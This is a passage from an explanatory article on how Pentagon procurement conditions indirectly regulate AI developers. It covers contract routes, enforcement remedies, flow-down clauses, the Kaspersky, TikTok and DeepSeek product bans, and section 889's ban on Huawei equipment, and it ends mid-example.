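# Defense procurement conditions as indirect regulation of AI developers

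## How a Pentagon contract binds a company

Defense procurement conditions are requirements that the United States Department of Defense writes into its contracts and that a supplier must accept to make the sale. Some concern only the goods, such as a delivery date or a test the product has to pass. Others concern the company itself, such as whose equipment it uses, how it stores data, and how much sick leave it gives its staff. Conditions about the company work as indirect regulation because a business that wants the contract has to follow them, even though no law imposes them on businesses in general.

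The technique matters for AI because the United States has few binding federal rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The Pentagon (which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) buys from most of them. In 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, as the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman recounts in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* The Pentagon's power to govern a developer's conduct as a customer, and to act against a developer that refuses, depends first on how federal contracts work.

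A regulation binds everyone within its scope until the government repeals it, while a contract condition directly binds only the companies that sign, and only for the length of the contract. But conditions also reach companies that have never dealt with the Pentagon, through their customers.

### From statute to clause

Most conditions start in an executive order or a statute, often the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. The FAR Council, made up of the White House procurement office, the Pentagon, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA, then turns the instruction into contract language for the whole government. It writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, which includes many standard clauses. The Pentagon adds its own rules and clauses in a supplement, the DFARS.

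A contracting officer, the official with authority to sign for the government, puts the applicable clauses into the contract. The company that signs with the government is the prime contractor. Some clauses, called flow-down clauses, require the prime contractor to copy them into its subcontracts and require its subcontractors to do the same in theirs. Since a 1963 decision of the Court of Claims, courts have treated certain mandatory clauses as part of a contract even when the contracting officer left them out.

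The full rulemaking process is slow. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2023, Congress barred agencies from buying products that contain certain Chinese-made semiconductors, and in 2026 the FAR Council was still proposing the rule. Part of that delay is deliberate, because Congress allowed five years before the ban takes effect. An agency can move faster by adopting a "class deviation", a standing permission to depart from the published FAR, and the current administration has rewritten the entire regulation that way. After an executive order of April 2025, the FAR Council posted model text online and agencies adopted it by deviation. The formal process of notice and public comment did not begin until June 23, 2026, but Pentagon contracting officers have had to use the rewritten rules for commercial purchases since February 1, 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition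 Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*. A memorandum can be quicker still. *Governance as a “Blocker”* describes how the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mandated "any lawful use" language in AI contracts.

Whatever its origin, a new clause does not change existing contracts, because the standard commercial terms allow changes only by written agreement between the parties. The law firm Wiley points out in *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* (2026) that one contractor may hold contracts under the original FAR, the deviation text and the final rules at the same time. A condition therefore reaches companies only as contracts are awarded or renewed, unless the Pentagon persuades existing suppliers to sign a modification. The proposed rules also include a sunset process, which OMB (2026), the White House budget office, describes as a comprehensive review with public input at least every four years. A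 clause based on a statute is much more likely to survive such a review than one that officials devised themselves.

### Three ways to buy a model

FAR Part 12 governs commercial purchases, meaning purchases of products and services that companies already sell on the open market. Agencies must buy these when they meet the agency's needs. The rewritten text, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2026), directs agencies to acquire software under the license the vendor customarily gives the public, to the extent that the license is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. Agencies generally may not require a vendor to give further rights unless both sides agree. An AI developer's license normally includes its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. This is why Tillipman writes in Washington Technology that usage restrictions are the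 ordinary consequence of buying commercial products on commercial terms. The same is true when an agency adds an AI feature to an office software license it already has, or orders from a GSA master agreement whose terms it can do little to change.

An agency can depart from this default by negotiating different terms or buying elsewhere if it concludes that the public license does not meet its needs. The standard terms also set an order of precedence for conflicts between documents. Part 12 places the license in an addendum, which ranks below the FAR and DFARS clauses that the contract incorporates, so those clauses prevail if they contradict the usage policy.

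Part 12 has a closed list of about eighty required clauses and variants, and a contracting officer generally needs a deviation to add any other. All but about thirteen of the listed clauses rest on a statute; the remainder come from executive orders or the regulators' own judgment. An agency can add a clause without a deviation, however, if its own supplement directs the clause's use in commercial purchases. The Pentagon can therefore attach a new condition to every commercial AI purchase by adding a rule to its supplement, the DFARS. The formal version of Part 12 that the FAR Council proposed on September 18, 2026 would still require mutual agreement for extra software rights and would still let agencies add clauses by deviation, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

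Pentagon rules also make it hard for a product to lose its commercial status. Once the Pentagon has bought an item that meets the commercial definition using Part 12 procedures, it must generally keep buying the item that way unless a senior contracting official determines otherwise in writing. Its contracting officers may also treat the products of "nontraditional" contractors (roughly, firms that have not recently worked under the government's full cost accounting rules) as commercial even when they do not meet the definition.

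**Negotiated FAR contract.** When a product is not commercial, the agency drafts the terms, invites proposals and negotiates from its draft under FAR Part 15. The contract carries the wider set of FAR and DFARS clauses, including cost and audit rules from which commercial sellers are exempt. Tillipman considers this the route with the most room for tailored terms on usage, data and transparency, though agencies often avoid it for AI because it is slow. Commercial purchases above $9 million generally use Part 15's procedures for handling proposals too, but keep Part 12's shorter list of clauses, so the clauses that apply depend more on whether the product is commercial than on whether the contract was negotiated.

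An **other transaction agreement** (OT) is a binding defense agreement outside the FAR system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists three uses: research, prototypes, and follow-on production of successful prototypes. Rules on solicitation, competition and pricing mostly do not apply, though procurement ethics and national security requirements do. Neither side's terms prevail by default, and hardly any standard clause applies unless the parties write it in. That freedom can let an agency secure broad rights or a developer embed restrictions. Outsiders have little recourse because the Government Accountability Office, which hears most protests over contract awards, generally has no jurisdiction over OTs. The Pentagon recorded 496 OT actions in fiscal year 2017 and 4,391 in 2022.

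The $200 million agreements that the Pentagon signed directly with frontier AI developers in 2025 were other transactions (OTs), the contracting route with the fewest ready-made conditions. The terms governing those companies' conduct therefore had to be negotiated.

### What a breach costs

| Means of enforcement | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection or withheld payment | The product or service does not conform to the contract | Repair or repeat work at the contractor's expense, a lower price, or no payment |
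| Termination for cause (in noncommercial contracts, "for default") | Default, breach of any term, or failure to give adequate assurance of future performance, usually after a notice and a chance to cure | No payment for work the government has not accepted, liability for damages, an entry in a federal database of contractor performance |
| Suspension and debarment | Evidence of fraud, serious breach or similar misconduct; a conviction is not necessary | No new contracts anywhere in the executive branch: temporarily during an investigation (suspension), or for a fixed period, generally up to three years (debarment) |
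| False Claims Act | A knowingly false claim for federal money, or a false statement material to one | Triple damages plus a penalty for each claim |

The first two remedies are ordinary contract law and put little more than the contract itself at risk. Debarment is meant to protect the government from unreliable suppliers rather than to punish them, but it may have the same effect as a punishment on a company that depends on federal sales.

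The False Claims Act can make a contractor's promises enforceable even when they concern conduct far from the contracted work. Liability usually rests on a certification, a contractor's formal statement that it meets a requirement. Companies make many certifications when they register to do business with the government, and the standard commercial terms incorporate them into each contract. A company that certifies falsely and then sends an invoice may have made a false claim. The company must have acted knowingly, which includes reckless disregard of the truth as well as lying, but not an honest mistake. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the falsehood must also be material to the government's decision to pay. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, which helps enforce conditions on a whole company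 because employees can see conduct that a contracting officer cannot.

Commercial terms otherwise let the government see rather little of what the company does. The government may inspect and test what the contractor delivers, and on larger contracts the Comptroller General may examine records directly pertinent to the transaction. Certification fills some of that gap, but only for conditions with a definite answer. A company's statement that it uses no equipment from a certain manufacturer is either true or false, whereas a statement that it makes reasonable efforts to keep its model objective would be very hard to litigate.

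The government may terminate a commercial contract "for its sole convenience", even if the contractor has not breached it. It must then pay for the share of work done and for reasonable charges that result from the termination. The contractor has no matching right in the Department of Energy text, and must keep performing while a dispute is pending. A developer that wants a right to end the contract has to negotiate one, most naturally in the license or another addendum.

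### A model at the end of a supply chain

Agencies often get access to a model through other companies rather than directly from its developer. For example, a developer might license its model to a cloud company, which offers it to all its customers. An integrator, a firm that assembles software systems for agencies, then buys access from the cloud company and builds an intelligence analysis tool for the Pentagon under a FAR contract. In this case, only the integrator has signed an agreement with the government.

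The payment, inspection and termination terms of a Pentagon contract bind only the integrator. The Pentagon has no contract with the developer to terminate. Only flow-down clauses can pass down the supply chain, and few are mandatory for commercial suppliers, though the number has grown. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2025), a trade group that objects to the growth, counted four mandatory flow-downs for commercial subcontracts in 1995 and 27 in January 2025. Contractors observe this limit. For example, the purchase terms of Textron Systems, a defense manufacturer, apply only the mandatory flow-downs to suppliers of commercial products or services.

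Some clauses would plausibly apply to the developer. The prohibition on human trafficking applies to subcontractors at every level, as do bans on supplying products from named companies, which the rewritten FAR gathers into a single clause on security prohibitions. Whether data protection clauses apply depends on where the data go. If the model runs entirely on the cloud company's servers and no Pentagon prompts reach the developer's own systems, those systems hold no Pentagon data for the clauses to protect, but the clauses may apply if prompts do reach the developer.

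A usage term works differently. Suppose the integrator's contract entitles the Pentagon to any lawful use of the tool. No standard clause extends that promise to the developer, whose usage policy still applies under the license it gave the cloud company. The integrator may be unable to deliver what it promised, and its contract is the one at risk of termination. The developer will feel commercial pressure to relax its policy, but neither the cloud company nor the integrator can compel it to do so unless their own contracts provide for that.

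The developer may not even be a subcontractor. For one type of contract, the standard commercial terms define a subcontract as an agreement to furnish supplies or services "for performance of the prime contract or a subcontract". A general licensing deal that covers all of the cloud company's customers fits that definition poorly, and if it falls outside, the mandatory flow-downs do not reach the developer either. The proposed FAR rules should make the mandatory clauses easier to find, since each rule has a table identifying the clauses that flow down to commercial subcontracts, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

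Two sanctions can reach even a developer that supplies the Pentagon only indirectly, through a cloud company and an integrator. The False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly causes another party to submit a false claim, so the developer can be liable without having signed a federal contract if it gives the cloud company a false assurance, knowing that the integrator will rely on it to get paid. The government can also debar the developer, and a standard clause restricts prime contractors from subcontracting with debarred firms.

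### Five questions for any condition

How far a procurement condition governs a developer comes down to five questions.

1. **Whom does it bind?** It may stop at the prime contractor, or flow down to suppliers that never chose to work for the Pentagon.
2. **Which part of the business does it govern?** A condition can apply to the delivered product, to the systems that hold government data, or to the whole company, including its work for private customers. The last kind is an enterprise-wide condition, and it comes closest to ordinary regulation.
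3. **How does the government check compliance?** Often it takes the company's word, in a certification. Sometimes it requires an outside assessment or inspects for itself.
4. **What does a breach cost?** The answer runs from a withheld invoice to triple damages and exclusion from all federal business.
5. **How can a firm leave?** It can decline to bid, let a contract expire, or negotiate a right to terminate. Whether that ends the matter depends on what else the government can do to a company that has stopped selling to it.

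## Bans on named products, from Kaspersky to DeepSeek

A ban on one company's products is the simplest condition the government can put on its purchases. Officials only have to check whether the product is present, not whether the company meets a standard. Congress and federal agencies have mostly used such bans against foreign technology companies, first for software that agencies bought and later for tools that contractors use in their own work.

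### Kaspersky, 2017 to 2024

In 2017, US government computers ran antivirus software from Kaspersky Lab, a cybersecurity company based in Moscow. Judge Tatel (2018) explains in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* that this worried American officials because antivirus software needs deep access to the machine it protects. Russian law also allowed the country's intelligence services to demand the company's help or intercept its traffic, so Kaspersky could expose federal systems without meaning to. When Senator Marco Rubio asked six heads of intelligence agencies whether they would install the software on their own computers, all six said no.

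On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a binding operational directive, a compulsory instruction to federal agencies about the security of their systems. Agencies had to identify the "Kaspersky-branded" products they used, plan to stop using them and start removing them after 90 days. The notice from DHS (2017) also gave Kaspersky a chance to respond before the department's final decision.

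Congress went further in December. Section 1634 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2018 started as a Senate committee's proposal to stop the Pentagon from using Kaspersky software, and Senator Jeanne Shaheen proposed extending it to the whole federal government. From October 1, 2018, no agency could use hardware, software or services "developed or provided, in whole or in part" by Kaspersky or its affiliates. The ban covered products sold under other brands and applied to national security systems, which the directive had exempted. It had no expiry date, and Kaspersky could not escape it by restructuring its business.

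The FAR Council turned the statute into a contract clause in 2018. The clause forbids contractors to supply Kaspersky products to the government or to use them in developing data or deliverables first produced under the contract. Contractors must include the clause in all subcontracts, including commercial ones. But a contractor could still run Kaspersky on its payroll computers, and the clause did not apply to households or to businesses with no federal work.

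The government needed a different power to reach those customers. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used its authority over technology transactions involving foreign adversaries to ban Kaspersky from selling to the US public. New sales had to stop in July and software updates at the end of September, which left existing copies steadily less useful, although people who kept using them faced no penalty. According to *BOD 17-01*, a page from CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency, the ban covers all of Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity products and services, without the exceptions in the 2017 directive. For almost seven years before the ban, the government had refused to run software that any American could legally buy. The Commerce power requires a foreign adversary's connection to the technology, so the government could not use it to follow a procurement ban on an ordinary American AI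 developer with a ban on sales to the public.

### Why Congress could name one company

Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the statute. It argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, which the Constitution forbids Congress to pass. American courts define a bill of attainder as a statute that singles out a person or group for punishment without a trial. Kaspersky had to show that section 1634 applied to it specifically and punished it. The government conceded the first point. It also did not dispute that the prohibition protects companies, and the court left that question open.

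The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit applied three tests to decide whether the statute was a punishment. It gave the most weight to the functional test, under which a law is not punishment if, given the type and severity of the burden it imposes, it can reasonably be said to serve some other purpose. A law counts as punishment under this test only if the burden is so disproportionate that the stated purpose looks like a pretext.

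Kaspersky argued that Congress could have chosen a milder measure, such as setting an expiry date, exempting services, letting the company qualify by leaving Russia, or relying on the ordinary debarment process. The court answered that debarment blocks new contracts, but would have let agencies keep the Kaspersky software they already had and let contractors buy its off-the-shelf products. Congress might therefore want a product ban as well. The other proposals would have either protected federal computers less well or spared Kaspersky very little.

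Kaspersky also objected that Congress had singled it out when many security firms operate in Russia. Tatel replied that Congress had expert testimony about Kaspersky and could reasonably conclude that its Russian ties differed from those of other firms. He relied on a 1977 Supreme Court decision upholding a law that placed Richard Nixon's presidential papers in government custody. The Court had reasoned that Nixon was "a legitimate class of one". Congress may deal with the most urgent threat first, and section 1634 also ordered a review of how agencies remove other suspect products.

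The historical test compares a law with the punishments that legislatures used to impose, such as banishment, confiscation and exclusion from a profession. Kaspersky said Congress had branded it disloyal. The court answered that the Supreme Court's earlier cases concerned people, some of whom had lost their livelihoods over their political allegiance, whereas Kaspersky could still sell security software to everyone except the federal government. It called the ban "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". The last test, whether the legislative record shows an intention to punish, did not help Kaspersky either, because the company could cite only a few remarks by Senator Shaheen, and these were about security.

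The bans did not require proof that Kaspersky had done anything wrong. Kaspersky Lab pointed out in its complaint that no court had ever made a finding against it, and that DHS officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence that it had helped anyone breach a government system. The court held that Congress did not have to wait for harm. The company's separate suit against the directive failed because the statute already banned everything the directive did, so winning would have gained it nothing. Kaspersky therefore never got a ruling on whether the department's evidence justified the directive.

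The judgment gives Congress wide room to stop buying from a named AI developer if it can point to a security risk in the product. It is weaker support for a law that also cut off private customers, because the court emphasized that those customers remained free to buy. A law that named an American developer over its political views would look more like the laws in the older cases the court distinguished. The prohibition restrains only Congress, so a company that officials exclude on their own authority, as they did with Anthropic in 2026, has to rely on other legal arguments.

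### TikTok and the contractor's own devices

The next ban came in December 2022, when Congress ordered agencies to remove TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from government devices. In June 2023 the FAR Council added a clause forbidding contractors to have or use the app on any information technology they use or provide under a federal contract, including equipment that belongs to their employees. The Kaspersky clause had already restricted some of the tools used to produce a deliverable, but the TikTok clause applied even when the app had nothing to do with the deliverable. An engineer who does work for a federal contract on her own phone cannot keep TikTok on it, though a colleague who never works on federal contracts can.

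### DeepSeek and section 1532

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its R1 model became widely known in January 2025, and by January 27 its app was the most downloaded in the US App Store. ExecutiveBiz's *Understanding DeepSeek & What It Means for GovCons* (2025) records that the Pentagon blocked access on its networks on January 28 and that on January 31 NASA barred its staff from using DeepSeek. The Navy issued its own ban. Texas was the first state to act, and IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists later restrictions on government personnel in New York, Tennessee and Virginia.

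On February 6, 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed banning DeepSeek from federal devices. Senator Josh Hawley's broader bill would have prohibited the import or use of Chinese AI. In *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (Inside Global Tech, 2025), the law firm Covington expected that the FAR Council could extend any device ban to all contractors, with no exemption for commercial purchases or the smallest purchases.

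Congress then included a ban in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Pentagon 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices. The term means any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", developed by DeepSeek, High-Flyer, or any entity that High-Flyer owns, funds, supports, or holds at least 20 percent of.

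The section treats other foreign AI less strictly. It defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" as a provider that meets any of these conditions:

- it appears on the government's Consolidated Screening List or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies;
- its domicile is in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea;
- it is subject to unmitigated ownership, control or influence by one of those countries.

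The Secretary of Defense only had to consider guidance removing such a company's AI, and only if he determined that it posed a national security risk. Both WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* overstate the section by summarizing it as an outright ban on AI from the four countries. Without guidance from the Secretary, section 1532 does not ban models from Alibaba or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers.

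The contractor clause forbids using covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract with the Department". A contractor can therefore keep using DeepSeek in its purely commercial work, whereas the ban on Huawei equipment extends to a contractor's use anywhere in the company. The clause also covers another company's AI if the Secretary issues guidance on it. The Secretary can waive the DeepSeek ban case by case for scientific research, for testing and analysis that national security requires, for counterterrorism and other military operations, or for mission-critical functions, but must then take steps to reduce the risk.

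Section 1532 contains no certification requirement, reporting duty or penalty. In 2026 the government added some of these through the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets DHS, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence order products excluded from federal purchases. All three have issued orders against DeepSeek, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). DHS signed its order for civilian agencies on July 24 and published it with reasons on October 20. The Pentagon's order appears without explanation in a spreadsheet on the government's contracting website.

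These orders operate through a FAR clause that many contracts already contain, so the government does not have to negotiate a change to each one. According to the law firm Wiley in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), the clause requires civilian contractors under the DHS order to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products or used them in contract work, and to report anything they find within three business days.

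### The company, the service or the weights

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download a copy, modify it and run it on their own computers. Kaspersky's antivirus software needed a continuing connection to Kaspersky for updates, but a copy of DeepSeek's weights can run on a server in Virginia without contacting DeepSeek.

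Most of DHS's reasons for its order concern DeepSeek's own service. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, the department objected that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the government can demand it, and that it collects personal details and tracks users online. It also warned that prompts could carry sensitive information to China. An American company that hosts the weights itself can avoid all of these problems. DHS added that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but according to IBTimes UK, the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is poor evidence about the weights. The stronger argument for banning the weights is precautionary, since it is very hard to rule out a hidden flaw in billions of numbers.

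Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek, so it applies to an unmodified model regardless of who hosts it. A contractor that switches from DeepSeek's app to an American cloud service running the same model no longer sends data to DeepSeek, but it still violates the ban.

Modified weights are harder to classify. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided for political reasons, and released the result as R1 1776. DeepSeek developed most of that model and Perplexity developed the rest. The Kaspersky statute would have covered such a mixture through the words "in whole or in part", which section 1532 lacks. Section 1532's reference to "successor" AI may not help, because on the most natural reading DeepSeek or High-Flyer must have developed the successor too. The Pentagon could still argue that light retraining does not turn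 DeepSeek's model into someone else's, and for R1 1776 that seems the better view. The argument weakens as the American company's share of the work grows, and the statute sets no threshold.

The DHS order deals with modified models more directly. It also requires civilian agencies to remove third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", wording that plainly covers a product built on retrained weights. Crowell & Moring note that the orders define the banned articles differently and that the civilian restrictions are broader. A modified model may therefore be clearly banned at a civilian agency but arguably allowed at the Pentagon.

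The broader wording has its own problem with distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Suppose an American developer trains a model partly on text that DeepSeek's model generated. The new model contains none of DeepSeek's weights, and DeepSeek did not develop it, so it probably falls outside section 1532's definition. But the developer arguably built it "using" DeepSeek, which would bring it under the DHS order. Read literally, the order might even cover ordinary software whose programmers asked DeepSeek for help with the code.

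Contractors will also find violations hard to detect. A supplier can offer a model over the internet under its own brand without revealing which weights it started from, and the contractor cannot inspect them. The law firm Freshfields advises that compliance with the NDAA provisions requires research into an AI system's origins and ownership. Contractors will probably have to ask suppliers for written assurances of a model's origin, backed by the threat of liability under the False Claims Act.

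A frontier developer that sells to the Pentagon typically trains one model for all its customers. If it trained that model on DeepSeek's output before it had any defense contract, it can argue that the use was not "with respect to the performance" of one. That argument is much weaker if it uses DeepSeek's output to train a new version during the contract and delivers that version to the Pentagon. The only safe course may be to keep DeepSeek out of training altogether. A condition limited to contract work would then also change the model the developer sells to everyone else.

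## Section 889 and the ban on using Huawei equipment anywhere in a company

Section 889 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019 goes further than the bans on Kaspersky, TikTok and DeepSeek. It bars federal agencies from contracting with a company that uses certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even if the company uses it only in work unrelated to its federal contracts. Because the condition covers the whole company, it is a useful test of how far the government can change a company's general conduct by threatening to stop buying from it.

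### What Congress prohibited

Section 889 became law on August 13, 2018. Its text, which the contracting website Wifcon reproduces in *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*, names five Chinese manufacturers and also covers their subsidiaries and affiliates. Huawei and ZTE make equipment for telephone and data networks, Hytera makes two-way radios, and Hikvision and Dahua make security cameras.

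All telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE counts as "covered" equipment. Products from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua count only when they are used for public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or another national security purpose. Services that use covered equipment count too. The Secretary of Defense, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the FBI, can extend the list to any company he reasonably believes the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to.

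Contractors call the section's two main prohibitions Part A and Part B. Part A, which took effect in August 2019, bars agencies from obtaining any equipment, system or service that uses covered equipment as a "substantial or essential component" or as critical technology. Part B, which took effect a year later, bars agencies from signing, extending or renewing a contract with "an entity that uses" such equipment, systems or services.

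Suppose a clothing company that runs its warehouse network on Huawei switches wants to sell uniforms to the Army. Part A allows the sale because the uniforms contain no Huawei equipment, but Part B forbids the Army to sign the contract because the company uses Huawei switches.

The FAR Council interpreted the phrase "an entity that uses" to cover a contractor's private business, which the statute does not expressly mention. Its contract clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), applies Part B "regardless of whether that use is in performance of work under a Federal contract". This is the natural reading, since Congress put no such limit on the word "uses" and had already dealt with the delivered product in Part A.

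Part B applies to contracts of any size and to off-the-shelf products. In *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), the Federal Register notice that put Part B into effect, the FAR Council reasoned that a contractor's use of the equipment is no less risky when its product is also sold to the public. An AI developer that sells an agency a few ordinary subscriptions under a FAR contract is therefore subject to the same ban as a shipbuilder. Other transaction agreements do not automatically include the FAR clause, but the Pentagon can add an equivalent term.

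For an AI developer, the ban mostly concerns the networks in its offices and data centers. Huawei switches that connect servers are clearly telecommunications equipment. Huawei's Ascend chips, used to train and run AI models, are a harder case because the statute covers the company's telecommunications equipment, not all its products.

### How a contractor complies

Section 889 formally restricts agencies, so the FAR Council needed a way to find out which companies use the equipment. It relies on the companies' own reports under three provisions, 52.204-24 to 52.204-26.

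A company starts with a "reasonable inquiry". It looks up the excluded manufacturers in the System for Award Management (SAM), the government's registration site for contractors, and then checks what it knows about the makers of its own equipment. The inquiry has to uncover information the company already has, mainly purchase records and similar documents, but it does not have to include an internal or outside audit.

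The company then states in SAM, once a year under 52.204-26, whether it uses covered equipment. The Council added this annual option in a second rule on August 27, 2020, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *FAR Council Publishes Interim Rule Prohibiting Contracts with Entities Using Certain Telecommunications* (2020). A company that answers "does not" can skip the separate statement that 52.204-24 otherwise requires with every offer. A company that answers "does" must complete that statement and describe the equipment. The contracting officer then decides whether an exception applies or to seek a waiver.

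The duty continues after the company wins the contract. Under 52.204-25, a contractor that discovers covered equipment, or is told of it by a subcontractor or anyone else, has one business day to report the supplier, brand and model. Within another ten business days, it must explain what it did to prevent the equipment's use and what more it will do. Reports about Pentagon contracts go to a Pentagon website.

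The statute exempts equipment that cannot route or redirect user traffic or see into the data it handles. It also lets agencies buy services that connect to someone else's facilities, such as roaming or backhaul (the links between local networks and the core of a telephone network). In 2020 the FAR Council interpreted this second exception as covering services an agency bought, but not services a contractor used itself. A company in a rural area could therefore lose its eligibility because of equipment its internet provider had installed. The Rural Wireless Association estimated that section 889 would affect at least a quarter of its member carriers.

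The head of an agency could give a company one waiver from Part B, which had to expire by August 13, 2022. The company had to justify the delay, list all the covered equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan for removing it. The agency had to consult the Director of National Intelligence, notify the Director and an interagency security council 15 days in advance, and inform Congress afterwards. The FAR Council expected the process to take at least a few weeks and pointed out that an agency in a hurry could choose another bidder.

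The Director of National Intelligence has a separate waiver power that does not expire, and is now the only official who can waive Part B. In August 2020 the Director gave the Pentagon a temporary waiver for low-risk purchases, initially until September 30, so the Pentagon, whose budget law contained the ban, was not ready to apply it in full on the first day.

### New numbers and a longer deadline

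The FAR overhaul has moved these provisions twice, first in the model text that agencies adopted by deviation (Department of Energy, *Part 40*, 2025) and then in a proposed permanent rule (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2026).

| | Original FAR | Deviation text, 2025 | Proposed rule, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's representation | 52.204-24 and 52.204-26 | 52.240-90 | 52.240-2 |
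| Contract clause | 52.204-25 | 52.240-91 | 52.240-3 |
| Time to report a discovery | One business day | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Under the deviation text, a company that submits an offer thereby represents that it does not use covered equipment, unless it discloses otherwise. This saves paperwork, but a company can now make the representation without anyone there having thought about it. The text also extends the exception for backhaul and similar services to a contractor's own use, which removes the problem with rural internet providers.

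The new clause groups its prohibitions by how much of a contractor's business they cover. The bans on Kaspersky and TikTok apply to goods supplied to the government and to work on the contract. Part B is listed separately under the heading "regardless of connection to contract", along with restrictions on doing business in Sudan and Iran. The clause therefore has few company-wide conditions, and they concern dealings with foreign companies or governments.

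The 2026 proposal would also partly define "use". The law firm Steptoe had complained in *Interim Rule Implements Section 889 Ban on Contractors Using Technologies* that the Council had not defined the word. Under the proposal, selling, maintaining, testing or providing warranty service for covered equipment would not by itself count as using it, and neither would an employee's use of a personal device. A contractor could then repair a customer's Huawei router without losing its federal business. Even without this change, Part B is narrower than the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic that officials claimed to impose on defense contractors in 2026.

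Both parts of section 889 were still in force under interim rules when the Council made this proposal. By then, companies had been following Part B for almost six years.

### What it cost

The FAR Council estimated in 2020 that Part B would cost industry at least $12 billion in its first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. It put the government's costs at $11 billion and then $2.2 billion a year. These figures are large for a rule about equipment from five manufacturers, but they give little information about the cost of doing without that equipment.

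About $11 billion of industry's first-year cost comes from filling in the statement that accompanies each offer. The Council assumed that each of 102,792 contractors would complete 378 statements a year, or roughly 39 million in total, and spend three hours on each at $94.76 an hour. Reading the rule accounts for another $813 million and staff training for $147 million. To calculate the government's cost, the Council assumed that officials would take three hours to review each statement. That is hard to believe, because most companies use the form to report that they do not use the equipment.

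The annual representation came six weeks after this estimate and made most of the separate statements unnecessary, so the real cost of paperwork was probably far below $11 billion. The Council also left out the cost of the inquiry itself and of removing and replacing equipment, because it had no reliable data on either. A company with offices in several countries could easily spend more on those than on forms, so the estimate is a poor guide to the total cost.

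The Council expected some contractors to pass on part of their costs and others to leave the federal market, particularly sellers of commercial products. The risk of losing sellers was greatest in areas of rapid innovation such as digital services, where the government is often a minor customer and the Pentagon had been trying to recruit new suppliers. The Council accepted this, along with the possibility that agencies would find no seller for some needs, in exchange for better security.

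### Evidence of compliance

There is little public evidence of how many contractors have removed covered equipment or how many have made false statements about it. The Council predicted, based on its experts' judgment, that about 5 percent of contractors, or 5,140 companies, would each file around five reports of covered equipment in the first year.

The best-known audit covers the products agencies buy. In July 2023 GSA's inspector general reported that vendors were offering prohibited telecommunications items on GSA's schedule contracts, the standing agreements that the whole government orders from. The inspector general criticized GSA for relying on vendors' own statements and for doing too little about repeat offenders.

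This is discouraging evidence for Part B as well. Any official can read the maker's name and model number of an item on a GSA price list, but Part B mostly concerns equipment in private offices and factories that no contracting officer visits. If self-reporting failed to keep banned products out of the government's own catalogues, it probably also missed some of the banned equipment that contractors use.

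The penalties for a false statement are still serious. According to the 2020 Federal Register notice, an inaccurate representation is a breach of contract and can lead to termination. It could also support a claim under the False Claims Act. But the definition of a reasonable inquiry protects a company that checks its records in good faith and misses something. For example, a tenant with no documents about a network its landlord installed can honestly report that it found nothing. A company that never checked would have a much weaker defense.

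### Which company the ban binds

Part B applies to the "entity" that contracts with the government. The FAR Council interpreted this as the legal entity that signs the contract, which limits the ban in two ways.

Part B, the ban on use, does not flow down to subcontractors. The Council reasoned that the statute required this, because an agency enters into a contract only with the prime contractor. Part A does flow down, because a banned component can enter the delivered product at any point in the supply chain. The deviation text keeps this difference.

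Part B also does not automatically cover a contractor's parent, subsidiaries or sister companies. In 2020 the Council considered extending it to those based in the United States, effective by August 2021, but it did not do so. The Council's summary of the changes proposed in 2026 does not mention such an extension.

Suppose an AI developer called Alder trains its models in the United States and has a sales office in Nairobi whose network runs on Huawei equipment. Alder creates a subsidiary, Alder Federal, which signs a FAR contract with the Pentagon. The result depends on what the two companies share:

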